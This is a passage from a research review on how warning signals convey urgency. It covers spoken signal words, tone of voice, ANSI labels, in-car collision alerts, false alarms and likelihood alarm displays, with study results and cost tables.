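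Hellier and colleagues used synthetic versions of Deadly, Danger, Warning, Caution and Note to relate speed to urgency. *Effects of Synthesized Voice Warning Parameters on Perceived Urgency* (Park and Jang, 1999) had already reported exponents for a whole phrase. Ten native English speakers and ten Koreans who had studied English for over ten years heard a warning about an oil leak in an imaginary car. They rated the urgency of each version by giving it a number and by drawing a line, with longer lines for greater urgency. The table compares the results with the later Plymouth exponents for tones.

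| Property | Exponent | Increase needed to double urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of speech | 1.69 | 1.5 times |
| Pitch of speech, native English speakers | 0.88 | 2.2 times |
| Pitch of speech, Korean listeners | 1.06 | 1.9 times |
| Speed of tones | 1.35 | 1.7 times |
| Pitch of tones | 0.37 | 6.5 times |

Speed again has the stronger effect, but pitch appears to matter far more in speech than in tones. Park and Jang's own first experiment, which varied speed, pitch, intonation and type of voice together, casts doubt on this. Raising the pitch from 125 to 255 Hz made the warning only 18% more urgent to native speakers and 38% more urgent to Koreans, while the exponents predict 87% and 112%. Raising the speed from 140 to 200 words a minute made it 70% more urgent, much closer to the predicted 83%, so the exponent for speed is the safer guide. Listeners probably gave pitch more weight when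 nothing else changed, and 255 Hz was also outside the range that the exponents came from.

The effect of speaking speed also appeared in a much larger sample. For *Analyzing crowdsourced ratings of speech-based take-over requests for automated driving*, Bazilinskyy and de Winter (2017) collected online ratings from 2,669 people in 95 countries. Each person heard 10 of 140 recorded requests to take over from a self-driving car. The faster the speech, the more urgent and commanding it seemed.

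Loudness does not fully explain how urgent a voice sounds. One of the synthetic voices in the same study sounded like a man shouting from a distance. Its average volume was about a quarter of the ordinary version's, yet its urgency averaged 3.34 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.95 for the ordinary version. It was also the least pleasant of the six voices and the hardest to understand, perhaps because it was quiet.

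Banbury, Tremblay and colleagues (2003), in *Using Auditory Streaming to Reduce Disruption to Serial Memory*, played spoken helicopter warnings at higher speeds and found that they sounded more urgent but were less clear. Losing some clarity matters more for speech than for a warning tone, because speech loses its main advantage if the pilot cannot make out words such as "engine fail".

### Meaning against tone of voice

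Some of the urgency in the Plymouth experiments came from the words themselves. Edworthy, Hellier and colleagues (2003), in *Acoustic, semantic and phonetic influences in spoken warning signal words*, tested eight words, first with real speakers. Listeners easily distinguished urgent from non-urgent versions, and also rated "deadly" and "danger" as more urgent than "attention" and "don't". The speakers might have put more feeling into "deadly", so the researchers repeated the experiment with synthetic voices whose acoustics they could control, and the differences between words remained.

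A third experiment tested whether the sounds in a word mattered more than its meaning by comparing the eight words with neutral words that sounded similar. The signal words scored significantly higher and largely kept their order, which is good evidence that listeners were responding to meaning.

How much of a spoken warning's urgency comes from the word's meaning and how much from the voice depends on the range of words and voices in the experiment, so no fixed percentage applies. Comparing "deadly" with "note" in two similar voices makes meaning look dominant, while comparing a shout with a murmur of the same word makes voice look dominant.

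In *Comparing Speech and Nonspeech Warnings*, Edworthy, Walters and colleagues (2000) made three versions of each of the spoken words "deadly", "warning" and "note", each with a different level of urgency, and did the same for three alarm sounds. Higher-priority warnings and versions made to be more urgent both received higher urgency ratings. Speech and alarm sounds were rated about equally urgent on average, but the ratings of the alarm sounds covered a wider range. Tones may therefore give designers more distinct levels of urgency, although listeners have to learn what the tones mean.

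When word and voice conflict, their effects seem to combine. Ljungberg, Parmentier and colleagues (2012), in *Listen Out! Behavioural and Subjective Responses to Verbal Warnings*, played occasional spoken warnings to people memorising a series of items on a screen. An urgent tone disrupted memory for the next item more than the word's emotional content did. The two did not interact, so an urgent tone had about the same effect whatever the emotional content of the word.

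*The impact of spoken action words on performance* suggests that a word's meaning might matter more than its urgency of tone when the word bears directly on what a person is doing. In the study, hearing "stop" slowed people's responses in a visual task, but hearing "press" did not. The task required pressing, so "press" may have prepared people to respond and cancelled out the distraction of hearing a word.

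A mild conflict between a signal word and the way it is spoken may even be useful. In the driving simulator experiments of *Acoustic and Semantic Warning Parameters Impact Vehicle Crash Rates* (2007), drivers heard "notice" or "danger" at 70 or 85 decibels just before a possible crash. The warnings of intermediate urgency, "danger" at 70 decibels and "notice" at 85, reduced crashes more than "notice" at 70 or "danger" at 85. Loudness is only one part of a tone of voice, so the result does not show that drivers would cope with a relaxed voice saying "danger".

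Official reports on the 2011 tsunami in Japan found that some people had not recognised the danger because the announcements over public loudspeakers were calm and polite. Fewer people died in municipalities where the announcements sounded urgent. Those places may also have had higher ground nearby or better evacuation plans, so the comparison cannot show how many lives the tone of voice saved.

Polite wording reduces urgency as well. Bazilinskyy and de Winter found that "Take over immediately" and "Danger: take over" were the most urgent of the phrases they tested, and "Could you please take over?" was the least urgent. Across 14 phrases, urgency correlated at 0.92 with how commanding a phrase seemed and at −0.72 with how pleasant it was. A designer who softens a request to avoid resentment should expect it to feel less urgent.

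### Language, culture and colour vision

Many of these experiments used students who spoke English as their first language. One exception was a 1995 study in which 298 schoolchildren, 70 undergraduates, 98 elderly people and 135 non-native English speakers rated how careful they would be after seeing each of 43 possible signal words. All the groups put the words in a similar order, though the younger children gave higher ratings than the undergraduates. Children and non-native speakers left some words blank, often those that undergraduates had rated as harder to understand. An unfamiliar word is a worse problem than one whose urgency is slightly misjudged, because it may convey nothing.

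The order may also hold in translation. In *Chinese perceptions of implied hazard for signal words*, 120 people from mainland China rated 16 Chinese signal words, and they perceived levels of hazard similar to those Americans perceived. A second experiment combined signal words with surrounding shapes. Neither experiment tested colour, which is the harder case because red stands for good fortune at a Chinese wedding. People may well keep that meaning separate from danger, as Americans do with red on a Valentine's card, but similar ratings for words are not evidence that they do.

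Tone of voice conveys urgency less reliably across languages. Park and Jang played five patterns of intonation, and the Korean listeners found a flat monotone the most urgent. Native English speakers heard no significant difference between the monotone and normal intonation. Park and Jang attributed this to Korean, in which speakers use stress only to emphasise a particular word. The explanation is tentative because each group had ten listeners, but a company that sells the same talking device worldwide has reason to test its voice in each market. Accent matters too, since Bazilinskyy and de Winter found that people in India understood an Indian-accented voice more easily than people elsewhere did.

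Some readers have trouble distinguishing colours, whatever their culture. About one man in twelve of northern European descent has difficulty telling reds from greens, and so may not see much of the difference that made "deadly" less alarming in green. On ANSI's panels, these readers can still read the signal word, and they can see that Danger has light letters on a dark background while Warning has dark letters on a lighter one. A plain coloured light or a coloured dot on a screen has no word or lettering to help them.

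### Rating a label and obeying it

A label that people rate as more hazardous does not necessarily make them behave more safely. Young and colleagues collected experiments that compared ANSI-style signs with plainer ones. In one, 37 people worked beneath a sign telling them to wear gloves and goggles while they mixed what they believed were chemicals. Nobody looked at either sign before starting to mix. Afterwards they rated how likely they would be to obey such a sign, from 0 to 100. The ANSI-style sign, with its orange background and the word Warning, averaged 87.6, and the plain one averaged 69.1.

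Studies of larger groups found no benefit from the format either:

- Of 420 racquetball players, 10% wore eye protection when the sign was plain text and 10% when it was in the ANSI style.
- Researchers watched 4,620 people approach a building with scaffolding over its doors. A sign made more of them use the safe door, but a coloured sign with the word Caution and a symbol worked no better than plain black text.
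- Ford gradually made the seat-belt labels in its Escort cars more like the ANSI style between 1991 and 1994. Among people in crashes serious enough for the car to be towed away, lap-belt use was 58% for the 1991 cars and 58% for the 1994 cars.

None of the researchers had set out to test the standard, and some of the signs did not follow it exactly. The signs being compared sometimes differed in content too, though Young and colleagues judged that these differences should have favoured the ANSI-style signs. The belt figures are the weakest evidence because they relied heavily on what people told investigators. The scaffolding experiment is stronger because it was large and the signs clearly affected behaviour. However, people may have learned all they needed to know about the hazard from seeing the scaffolding, in which case the colour of the signs would have made little difference.

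One experiment does link colour to behaviour. In the second part of the 1995 study of coloured signal words, 65 undergraduates used a pool-water test kit and a two-part adhesive, each with a warning to wear gloves. A higher proportion wore gloves when the warning was red than when it was green or black. The students handled products that carried the warning, while the people mixing chemicals had only a sign on the wall. Colour may therefore affect behaviour mainly when people are already looking at the label and the hazard is not obvious.

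Wogalter and colleagues' model of warnings helps explain the gap. In the model, people have to notice a warning, understand it, believe it and feel motivated before they act on it. In a rating experiment, the researcher makes sure that people look at the label. Participants also don't have to find and wear goggles, which can take time and be uncomfortable.

Wogalter and colleagues recommend placing warnings close to the hazard, and they report that people notice a warning more often if they have to handle it to use the product. However, people who notice a warning do not always read it. In another experiment that Young and colleagues describe, people had to remove an ANSI-style label before they could open a filing cabinet. The label told them to load the bottom drawer first. Of 84 people, 82 noticed the label, but only 14 loaded the bottom drawer first, and 10 of those 14 had not read any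 of the label. The researchers suggested that a distinctive format may help people recognise safety information and skip it.

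## Alerts in cars

A car may have to alert its driver to an imminent crash, a soft tyre and a new e-mail using only loudspeakers, lights and perhaps a vibrating seat. Drivers rarely get any training in what the signals mean. They can also switch many of them off, which airline pilots usually cannot do. If a signal irritates drivers every day, it may be off when they need it, so designers have to consider how annoying an urgent signal is as well as how effective it is.

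### Urgency and annoyance

In three experiments, Marshall, Lee and Austria (2007), in *Alerts for in-vehicle information systems*, had 72 people rate the urgency and annoyance of sounds that stood for an imagined collision warning, navigation alert or e-mail notification. Every property that the researchers varied affected both ratings. Four affected urgency substantially more than annoyance: the length of each pulse, the gap between pulses, the share of the alert filled with sound, and the type of sound. Others, such as how abruptly the sound began and ended, did not clearly affect urgency more than annoyance.

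How appropriate people found a sound was closely related to how urgent it seemed when it was a collision warning, and to how annoying it was when the message was less urgent. A designer can therefore accept some annoyance in a collision warning, but annoyance has no benefit in an e-mail alert.

These participants only had to imagine driving. In *Auditory alerts for in-vehicle information systems*, Wiese and Lee (2004) put 16 drivers in a simulator, where they followed another car and answered e-mails by voice. Sometimes the car ahead braked and a collision warning sounded. Half of the warnings were false. The more urgent version of the warning was 17 decibels louder than the less urgent one and contained almost no silence.

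| Average | Less urgent version | More urgent version |
|---|---|---|
| Rated urgency (0 to 10) | 4.98 | 4.93 |
| Rated annoyance (0 to 10) | 4.35 | 5.30 |
| Rated appropriateness (0 to 10) | 5.59 | 4.86 |
| Rated workload (0 to 7) | 1.78 | 2.08 |
| Time from releasing the accelerator to braking | 584 ms | 780 ms |

Drivers released the accelerator about 325 ms sooner with the more urgent version but then took about 200 ms longer to move to the brake, so they began braking roughly 130 ms earlier. A car at 60 mph travels about 3.5 metres in that time. Drivers also braked slightly less hard, and Wiese and Lee concluded that starting earlier had let drivers slow down in a more controlled way.

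The drivers rated this version as more annoying and less appropriate, but not more urgent. This may be because they heard only one version of the collision warning in each 12-minute drive and rated it afterwards, with nothing to compare it to. Or they may have rated the message rather than the sound, since they found collision warnings more urgent than e-mail alerts whichever versions they heard.

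A second experiment, with 16 new drivers, used warnings that differed much more in their proportion of silence. Sounds with these densities had scored 38 and 61 for urgency in an earlier listening test, but the difference in urgency was no longer significant in the simulator. Drivers again rated the denser warning less appropriate (4.13 against 5.61), and this time it did not significantly speed up their release of the accelerator. They also took about a quarter of a second longer to move from the accelerator to the brake with the denser warning, which is hard to count as a benefit without an earlier release.

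Loudness may explain why only the first experiment found a faster release. The quieter warning in that experiment was 7 decibels above the background noise, less than the 15 Patterson recommended for flight decks. Wiese and Lee had reason to think drivers could hear it, because it had worked in earlier experiments and its frequencies were well separated from the noise. But the louder warning may still have been easier to notice. If so, little of the 325 ms difference was due to urgency.

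Urgency mapping predicts that driving should feel easier when the collision warning sounds much more urgent than the e-mail alert. The correlation between this difference in urgency and workload was close to zero in the first experiment and −0.22 in the second. The combined annoyance of the two sounds correlated more strongly with workload, at 0.23 and 0.52. Drivers who were struggling may have found every sound more annoying, so this does not prove that annoying sounds made the driving harder.

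### When two alerts come close together

Wiese and Lee also tested e-mail alerts that came just before a collision warning. When the alert came 300 ms before the warning, drivers took 240 ms longer to release the accelerator. When it came one second before, they released it 270 ms sooner than without an e-mail.

The delay fits a well-known limit on attention, in which people who are still choosing a response to one signal are slow to respond to the next. The improvement was unexpected. Wiese and Lee suggest that drivers who heard the e-mail alert prepared for a distraction by easing off the accelerator. Drivers got faster with practice whether or not there was an e-mail, which counts against the alternative explanation that they had learned that an e-mail often came before a collision warning.

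In drives with the more abrupt e-mail alert, people reacted more than 850 ms faster to braking that did not coincide with any e-mail. Wiese and Lee found this difficult to explain. Such a large difference when no alert was playing suggests that averages from 16 drivers can be unstable, which is a reason for caution about the whole experiment.

Experiments on test tracks also suggest that a second signal does not necessarily overwhelm a driver. In *Human Factors for Connected Vehicles*, Lerner, Robinson and colleagues (2014) found that people responded faster to a crash warning when a routine message had appeared on the same display three seconds before. In another of their experiments, drivers received a warning about the car ahead and, on average 2.8 seconds later, one about a car in the next lane. These drivers generally responded more appropriately than those who received only the first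 warning, and they preferred having both.

The safest course is still to avoid playing unimportant sounds in moments of danger. Wiese and Lee propose that a car hold back e-mail alerts whenever its sensors detect signs that a collision may be developing. Delaying an e-mail barely inconveniences the driver, so the car can do this even on weak evidence. Cutting off a phone call would be harder to justify.

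### Sound, light and vibration on one scale

Designers need a common measure to make a light, a sound and a vibration feel equally urgent. Carryl Baldwin, a psychologist who studied warnings at George Mason University, and several colleagues developed one for the project that Lerner and colleagues describe. Students rated the urgency, annoyance and acceptability of signals on a slider from 0 to 100. They heard sounds over headphones, felt vibrations on the forearm and saw coloured panels, each containing a word, on a picture of a dashboard. Other students later rated similar signals while driving in a simulator.

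For each property, the researchers fitted Stevens's power law to the ratings. The constant *k* and the exponent *m* differ from one property to another, but urgency is on the same scale every time. To find the signal that should produce a chosen urgency *U*, a designer rearranges the law:

physical value = (*U* ÷ *k*)^(1/*m*)

As a made-up example, suppose that the physical value is the number of pulses in 2.5 seconds, with *k* = 20 and *m* = 0.8 for sound, and *k* = 25 and *m* = 0.5 for vibration. An urgency of 60 then requires 3.9 pulses of sound (one every 630 ms) or 5.8 pulses of vibration (one every 430 ms). Lerner and colleagues built a prototype tool that converts urgency to physical values and back.

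The method works best for properties with a natural physical scale, such as speed. The researchers converted colours to wavelengths, from 510 nanometres for green to 645 for red. Red's wavelength is only 1.26 times as long as green's, so if red felt twice as urgent as green, the exponent would be about 3. This would not make colour a stronger cue than speed, because doubling the wavelength of green light would make it invisible. Exponents for colour and speed are therefore not directly comparable, although the urgency ratings are. The slider also stopped at 100, which may have lowered the exponents, as it probably did in the Plymouth experiments of 1989.

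How much annoyance came with added urgency depended on whether the alert was a sound, a vibration or a light. According to *Equating Perceived Urgency Across Auditory, Visual, and Tactile Signals* (2012), the gap between pulses affected urgency more than annoyance for sounds and vibrations, but had relatively little effect for flashing lights, so a designer who wants a light to seem urgent has to rely mainly on its colour and wording. *High visual salience of alert signals can lead to a counterintuitive increase of reaction times* cites a simulated driving study in which vibration produced the largest increase in urgency for a given increase in annoyance.

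### Did the ratings predict driving?

Lerner and colleagues tested the scale on 66 drivers in a moving simulator. Each driver received warnings through only one of the three senses and faced four situations that could end in a crash, such as a car cutting in and braking. One situation had no warning. The other three had warnings, one each of low, medium and high urgency, given 1.8 seconds before the collision would occur.

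| Intended urgency | Silence between pulses of sound | Silence between vibrations | Panel with the word "Warning" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 302 ms | 238 ms | Black on green |
| Medium | 118 ms | 118 ms | Black on yellow |
| High | 9 ms | 50 ms | White on red |

The scale predicted the drivers' post-drive ratings fairly well, except that colour separated the three levels less clearly than expected. The researchers attributed this to a yellow speed message that was always visible near the warnings and probably made the yellow panel less noticeable.

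The link between urgency and behaviour was weaker. Drivers who received a warning crashed less often overall, but whether they heard, saw or felt it made no significant difference. When a car cut in, 10 of 16 drivers crashed without a warning. Warnings did not significantly reduce the number of these crashes, but they reduced the speed at impact, and the highly urgent sound reduced it more than the lights and vibrations did.

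This last result is the best sign that urgency helped, but it comes from very few drivers. About 50 received a warning in the cut-in situation, spread over nine combinations of sense and urgency, and severity was measured only for those who crashed. The result also compares sound with the other senses, so it does not show that an urgent sound worked better than a milder one.

Drivers found the sounds the most annoying and least acceptable of the three kinds of warning. Acceptability meant how likely someone would be to own or drive a car with a similar alert, so a low score suggests what buyers might reject or switch off. Drivers found the red panel highly urgent and more acceptable than sounds or vibrations of similar urgency. However, the panel was large and at eye level, and a small light on the dashboard would be easier to miss. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle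 Alerts*, published in 2026, also notes that visual alerts are easier to miss outside the driver's field of view.

### Sounds that drivers recognise as warnings

Later work by Baldwin and colleagues for NHTSA asked a simpler question: which sounds do people immediately take for a crash warning? The five criteria that NHTSA tested on the road were:

- a base frequency from 1,000 to 2,500 Hz
- at least three harmonic components
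- full volume for at least 70% of the time
- gaps of more than 15 ms but no more than 125 ms
- pulses of 200 ms or less

In ordinary cabin noise, between 84% and 98% of drivers classed sounds that met the first four criteria as alarms. People were quickest to classify sounds that met nearly all the criteria or none. Sounds that met only a few took longer, presumably because they were ambiguous. This is a problem for anyone designing a signal of medium urgency.

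In a desktop simulator, drivers who heard a sound that met all five criteria had the fewest collisions, and those who heard a sound outside the frequency range had the most. The difference was significant only after the researchers combined the eight conditions into four groups. In a moving simulator, the sound that met all the criteria did not significantly reduce the number of first collisions. But drivers who heard it and still crashed hit the other car at 31 mph on average, compared with 45 mph for those who had no warning. A car at 31 mph has slightly less than half the kinetic energy it has at 45 mph, so the crash would be much less severe.

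In this work, drivers on the road felt nine vibration patterns through the seat and most often classed each one as a social notification, such as a text message. Vibration may annoy people less partly because they do not take it for a warning. When music was playing, however, drivers still noticed the vibrations but missed three of the shorter sounds more than half the time. In an earlier on-road experiment, NHTSA found that cabin noise could also substantially interfere with how urgent a sound seemed and what people thought it meant.

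### Spoken collision messages

The simulator result in which "notice" worked best when loud and "danger" when quiet comes from Baldwin and May (2005), *Verbal Collision Avoidance Messages of Varying Perceived Urgency Reduce Crashes*. If moderate urgency does work best, a warning that is too urgent may not only irritate drivers but also prevent fewer crashes.

In two experiments published in 2011, people in a simulated driving task rated and responded to collision messages, spoken by a woman in the first experiment and a man in the second. As the voice got louder, from 2 decibels below the background noise to 10 decibels above it, people found the messages more urgent and responded faster, but also found them more annoying. The wording had more influence when the voice was quiet.

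The two sets of results are compatible because people can respond faster to a loud message without being better at avoiding the crash. They may brake too hard or steer the wrong way. Part of the gain in speed must come from being able to hear the words, since speech quieter than the background noise is hard to follow. Designers can conclude that a message has to be clearly audible, and that strong wording at high volume might do harm. The evidence for harm comes from one combination of word and volume in one simulator, so the experiment needs repeating.

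Speech can also make an alert feel more urgent without making it harsher. *Multimodal In-Vehicle Hypoglycemia Warning for Drivers With Type 1 Diabetes* compared three ways to warn drivers of low blood sugar. The table gives the average ratings.

| Warning | Urgency, simulator | Annoyance, simulator | Urgency, real driving | Annoyance, real driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.88 | 2.25 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
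| Voice | 2.88 | 0.88 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Voice and light | 3.12 | 0.50 | 3.6 | 1.1 |

Drivers rated the voice and light together as more urgent and less annoying than the standard warning in both settings. The type of warning had no significant effect on skin conductance, a measure of bodily arousal, so there is no sign that the extra urgency came from alarming people. Drivers with diabetes have good reason to want this message, and might be less patient with a voice warning about low tyre pressure. The ratings nevertheless show that urgency and annoyance do not always rise together. Other research on drivers likewise found that a sound's physical properties alone cannot predict annoyance, because its learned meaning and its fit with the event also matter.

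### Graded alerts

A single-stage warning sounds only when the danger passes a threshold. A graded warning applies urgency mapping to one hazard over time, becoming stronger as the danger grows. For example, it may get louder as the driver closes in on the car ahead.

Two experiments published in 2004 compared how these strategies affected drivers who were using an e-mail system. Graded warnings gave drivers a greater safety margin and led to fewer inappropriate reactions to unnecessary warnings. Drivers also trusted them more. A likely reason is that an unnecessary graded warning usually stops while it is still mild, so it disturbs the driver little.

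Some of the benefit may come from warning people earlier. In *Investigating the effect of urgency and modality of pedestrian alert warnings*, Large, Kim and colleagues (2019) found that earlier warnings about pedestrians gave a greater margin of safety. Drivers accepted them as readily as later ones, although many of the early warnings were false. Adding a visual cue to the sound made drivers feel more confident but did not improve their driving. In an international survey about self-driving cars, people preferred combined signals for urgent requests to take over, but sound alone when there was more time.

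Drivers can probably use only a few grades of urgency. Lerner and colleagues showed people 78 driving situations and asked how important it was to receive information about each one immediately. The answers suggested three groups: high threats that require immediate action, situations that call for caution, and information that requires no action. Almost all of the highest-rated situations were events no more than five seconds away. The three groups resemble the three levels used on flight decks, although drivers had no training in those levels.

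Roberts, Baldwin and Lewis (2016), in *CRASINS*, suggest letting drivers set the range of intensities they find acceptable, then having the designer space the levels of urgency within that range. This should make drivers less likely to switch the alerts off, but a driver who chooses a very narrow range may be unable to tell the levels apart. The top of the range also has to be loud enough to hear over music.

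For an imminent crash, a stronger signal is worth some annoyance if it makes the warning easier to hear or recognise. Simulator studies give little evidence that urgency beyond that point helps. Wiese and Lee's denser warning mainly seemed less appropriate, and shouting "danger" may have been counterproductive. A soft tyre seldom calls for a response within a second, so an urgent sound would irritate the driver with almost no benefit. Grading warnings lets a car keep its harshest signal for the last few seconds before a crash, and drivers who seldom hear that signal have less reason to switch it off.

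## Urgent alarms that are often false

Half of the collision warnings in Wiese and Lee's simulator were false, and many real alarms are false even more often. People who learn that an alarm is often false respond to it more slowly or less often, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. If designers make the alarm sound more urgent to win back those responses, it will still be false just as often.

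### Why good detectors give false alarms

The reliability of an alarm is the share of its alarms that are true:

reliability = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms)

Reliability depends on how rare the hazard is as well as how good the detector is. In *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, Bustamante and Bliss (2005) simulated a monitor that checked two aircraft engines every second for half an hour. It detected 99% of problems and gave a false alarm in about 5% of the seconds without one. But each session contained 18 problems and more than 1,700 trouble-free seconds, so the monitor gave 18 true alarms and 82 false ones, a reliability of 18%.

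Rare emergencies have the same effect on hospital alarms, and the arithmetic also applies to AI agents that flag risky actions.

### Responding as often as the alarm is true

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true, a pattern called probability matching. The other 10% responded to all the alarms or none.

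Probability matching is a poor strategy for people who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose that 75% of alarms are true and that missing a hazard is as bad as responding needlessly. Someone who responds to every alarm makes the right choice 75% of the time. Someone who matches, by responding to a random 75% of alarms, is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). If missing a hazard is worse than responding needlessly, as it usually is, matching falls even further behind responding to every alarm.

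*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 people, in which between 10% and 90% of alarms were true. In the first experiment, people could not check an alarm. When half of the alarms or fewer were true, most people either responded to about the same share of alarms as were true or ignored nearly all of them. In the second, people could look at the underlying data, and the cry-wolf effect, the tendency to ignore alarms that are often false, was much smaller. It also shrank when checking took more effort, although a heavier workload affected the result. Much of the cry-wolf effect may therefore come from having no good way to check alarms.

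Trained professionals may not match how often they respond to how reliable the alarms are. Newlin, Bustamante and Bliss (2008), in *Alarm Relevance and Reliability*, had 20 commercial pilots fly a simulated round trip between Washington and Boston with 20 cabin pressure alarms, of which either 60% or 80% were true. Newlin (2008) reports, in a thesis with the same main title, that the pilots responded at both reliabilities, although they trusted the more reliable system more. Unlike students in a laboratory, airline pilots learn to follow a procedure for each alarm. Both reliabilities were also fairly high, so the pilots might have behaved differently if most of the alarms had been false.

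### Does urgency bring the responses back?

Bliss and colleagues varied both the urgency and the reliability of alarms. The least urgent alarm was a green light with a mild cockpit sound, the next was yellow with a more urgent sound, and the most urgent was red with the most urgent sound. Urgent alarms were no more likely to be true than mild ones, so the design separated the effect of urgency from that of reliability.

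Bliss (1993) concluded in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect* that urgency "modestly but significantly" altered how often, how fast and how accurately students responded. This dissertation used the same number of students and the same reliabilities. Most students still matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability. For someone who matches exactly, a drop in reliability from 75% to 25% cuts the response rate by 50 percentage points, and a modest effect of urgency would leave most of that loss in place.

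Bliss, Dunn and Fuller looked for ways to reverse the cry-wolf effect in another experiment in 1995. By 2004, researchers had found that more urgent alarm tones significantly improved responses that mistrust had weakened. In an experiment on spoken alarms that year, forty psychology students heard urgent and non-urgent versions from a more reliable and a less reliable system while they worked on several other tasks. The students responded more appropriately to the urgent versions.

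The experiment measured how often, how quickly and how appropriately students responded, and the reported benefit of urgency was that they responded more appropriately. This is arguably better than an increase in how often they responded, because simply responding more often to an unreliable alarm also means responding to more false alarms.

Making an alarm seem more urgent can therefore recover some of the responses lost to false alarms, at least among students in short laboratory sessions. It is much less certain that the gain lasts. People might respond more to a red light than a green one for an afternoon, even if the red light is wrong three times out of four, but stop doing so after a year on the job.

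### Alarms that show how likely the hazard is

In *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988), Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed alarms that show how probable the hazard is, instead of making every alarm more urgent. An ordinary alarm has one threshold and gives the same signal whenever the evidence exceeds it. A likelihood alarm has at least one more threshold, so weak evidence produces one signal and strong evidence another. Likelihood alarms differ from the graded collision warnings in cars, which grow stronger as a crash gets closer. Sorkin and colleagues tested only four people and found a benefit only when workload was high.

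Bustamante and Bliss later compared the two approaches with 30 students, using their engine monitor. The ordinary version always showed a yellow circle with the word "Warning" and played a 500 Hz tone. The likelihood version used that signal for 84 of the 100 alarms, and only four of those 84 were true. For the other 16 alarms, of which 14 were true, it showed a red circle with the word "Danger" and played a 2,500 Hz tone. To respond, students had to leave their other tasks and look up the engine's temperature and pressure.

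| Alarms that students responded to | Ordinary alarm | Likelihood alarm |
|---|---|---|
| All | 54% | 37% |
| True | 56% | 80% |
| False | 54% | 27% |

Students responded to fewer alarms but caught more of the real problems, especially when they were busy.

The scoring rules show what the likelihood alarm made possible. A student who checked an alarm and then dealt with it correctly earned 3 points if it was true and 0 if it was false. Ignoring an alarm cost 3 points if it was true and earned 1 if it was false. If *p* is the chance that the alarm is true, then on average

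points for checking = 3*p*

points for ignoring = 1 − 4*p*

Checking improves the expected score when *p* is more than 1/7, or about 14%. The ordinary alarm was true 18% of the time, so students would have scored best on the engine task by checking every alarm, but they checked only about half. With the likelihood alarm, the best policy was to check every red alarm and ignore every yellow one. A student who followed it would have caught 14 of the 18 problems and ignored the alarms for the other four. That policy is acceptable in a game where each missed problem loses 3 points, but not where a missed problem could be an engine fire.

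### More levels, or fewer false alarms

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, tested whether more alarm levels help. Forty-four students ordered chemicals for an imaginary plant while an automatic system inspected 100 containers and gave 68 alerts. The students decided whether to repair each container without being able to check it. They lost 2 points for each needless repair or missed fault.

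| System | Alert | Share that were true | Alerts students responded to |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Students made the fewest wrong decisions with three alert levels and the most with one. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs, but the number of missed faults did not fall significantly. The table suggests this is because the cry-wolf effect had shifted to the yellow alerts. Students responded to every red alert but ignored most yellow ones, and in the two-level system about half of the real faults triggered a yellow alert.

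A later experiment with 60 students added a stricter one-level alarm, which sounded only when the evidence was fairly strong. When it sounded, it was right 69% of the time, and everyone who used it followed it. By design it stayed silent for roughly a quarter of the faulty containers, yet its users missed significantly fewer faults than users of any other system, including one with three alert levels. Most students using the three-level system ignored its weakest alerts, as if they meant all was well.

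This result is a strong argument for removing false alarms instead of grading them. Designers resist doing so because a strict alarm misses some hazards, and they may be blamed for those it misses. The result also depends on faults being common. In this case, 30% of the containers were faulty. With a much rarer hazard, even a strict alarm could be false most of the time.

Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues (2012), in *Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulator*, found that graded alarms helped in a study of 60 students. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, students scored 0.92 at telling true alarms from false ones for one type of fault with graded alarms, and 0.47 without. This difference is not very informative, because the ungraded true and false alarms were identical. Grading also helped students diagnose a second fault whose indicators were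 sometimes misleading (0.76 with grading, 0.66 without), which is better evidence that they used the extra information.

*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026), the newest test, is less favourable to graded messages. In it, 18 graduate students searched images of baggage for weapons with an automatic aid. One version of the aid judged each bag "Danger" or "Safe", while the other could also choose "Warning" or "Possible safe" when it was less sure. The two versions gave similar results when 70% or 80% of the aid's judgements were correct. At 90%, people did significantly worse with the graded messages, and worse than the aid would have done alone. The hedged messages may have encouraged them to overrule an aid that was usually right. Only six people worked at each level of reliability, so the result needs repeating, but it suggests that extra levels might do harm.

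### How bad or how likely

Bustamante and Bliss marked the alarms that were more likely to be true with red, the word "Danger" and a high pitch. All three are also standard ways to make a warning feel urgent, so the students may have responded partly to the urgency. Bustamante and Bliss argue that reliability outweighs urgency and cite an experiment by Burt and colleagues, but that experiment studied learned urgency and is only indirect evidence about false alarms. An experiment that gave the milder signal to the alarms more likely to be true could separate the effects of likelihood and urgency.

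The same cues can indicate how serious a harm would be or how likely a problem is. Warning ranks above Caution on an ANSI label because the injury would be more serious, while red ranks above yellow in a likelihood alarm because the problem is more probable. Ragsdale and colleagues expect graded alarms to direct operators to faults with high "magnitude and/or probability", although their alarms differed only in probability.

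The difference matters most when a severe hazard is unlikely or a minor one is likely. For example, a factory might have one alarm for a gas leak and another for a clogged filter.

| | Gas leak | Clogged filter |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an alarm is true | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Loss if staff ignore a real fault | $1,000,000 | $2,000 |
| Expected loss from ignoring an alarm | $1,000 | $1,000 |
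| Cost of checking | $100 | $100 |
| Cost of the remedy | $50,000 (shut the plant) | $300 (new filter) |
| Average cost of checking first | $150 | $250 |

The expected loss from ignoring an alarm is the chance that it is true multiplied by the loss if it is. This is the same for both alarms, and staff should check both because ignoring them leads to far greater losses on average than checking them.

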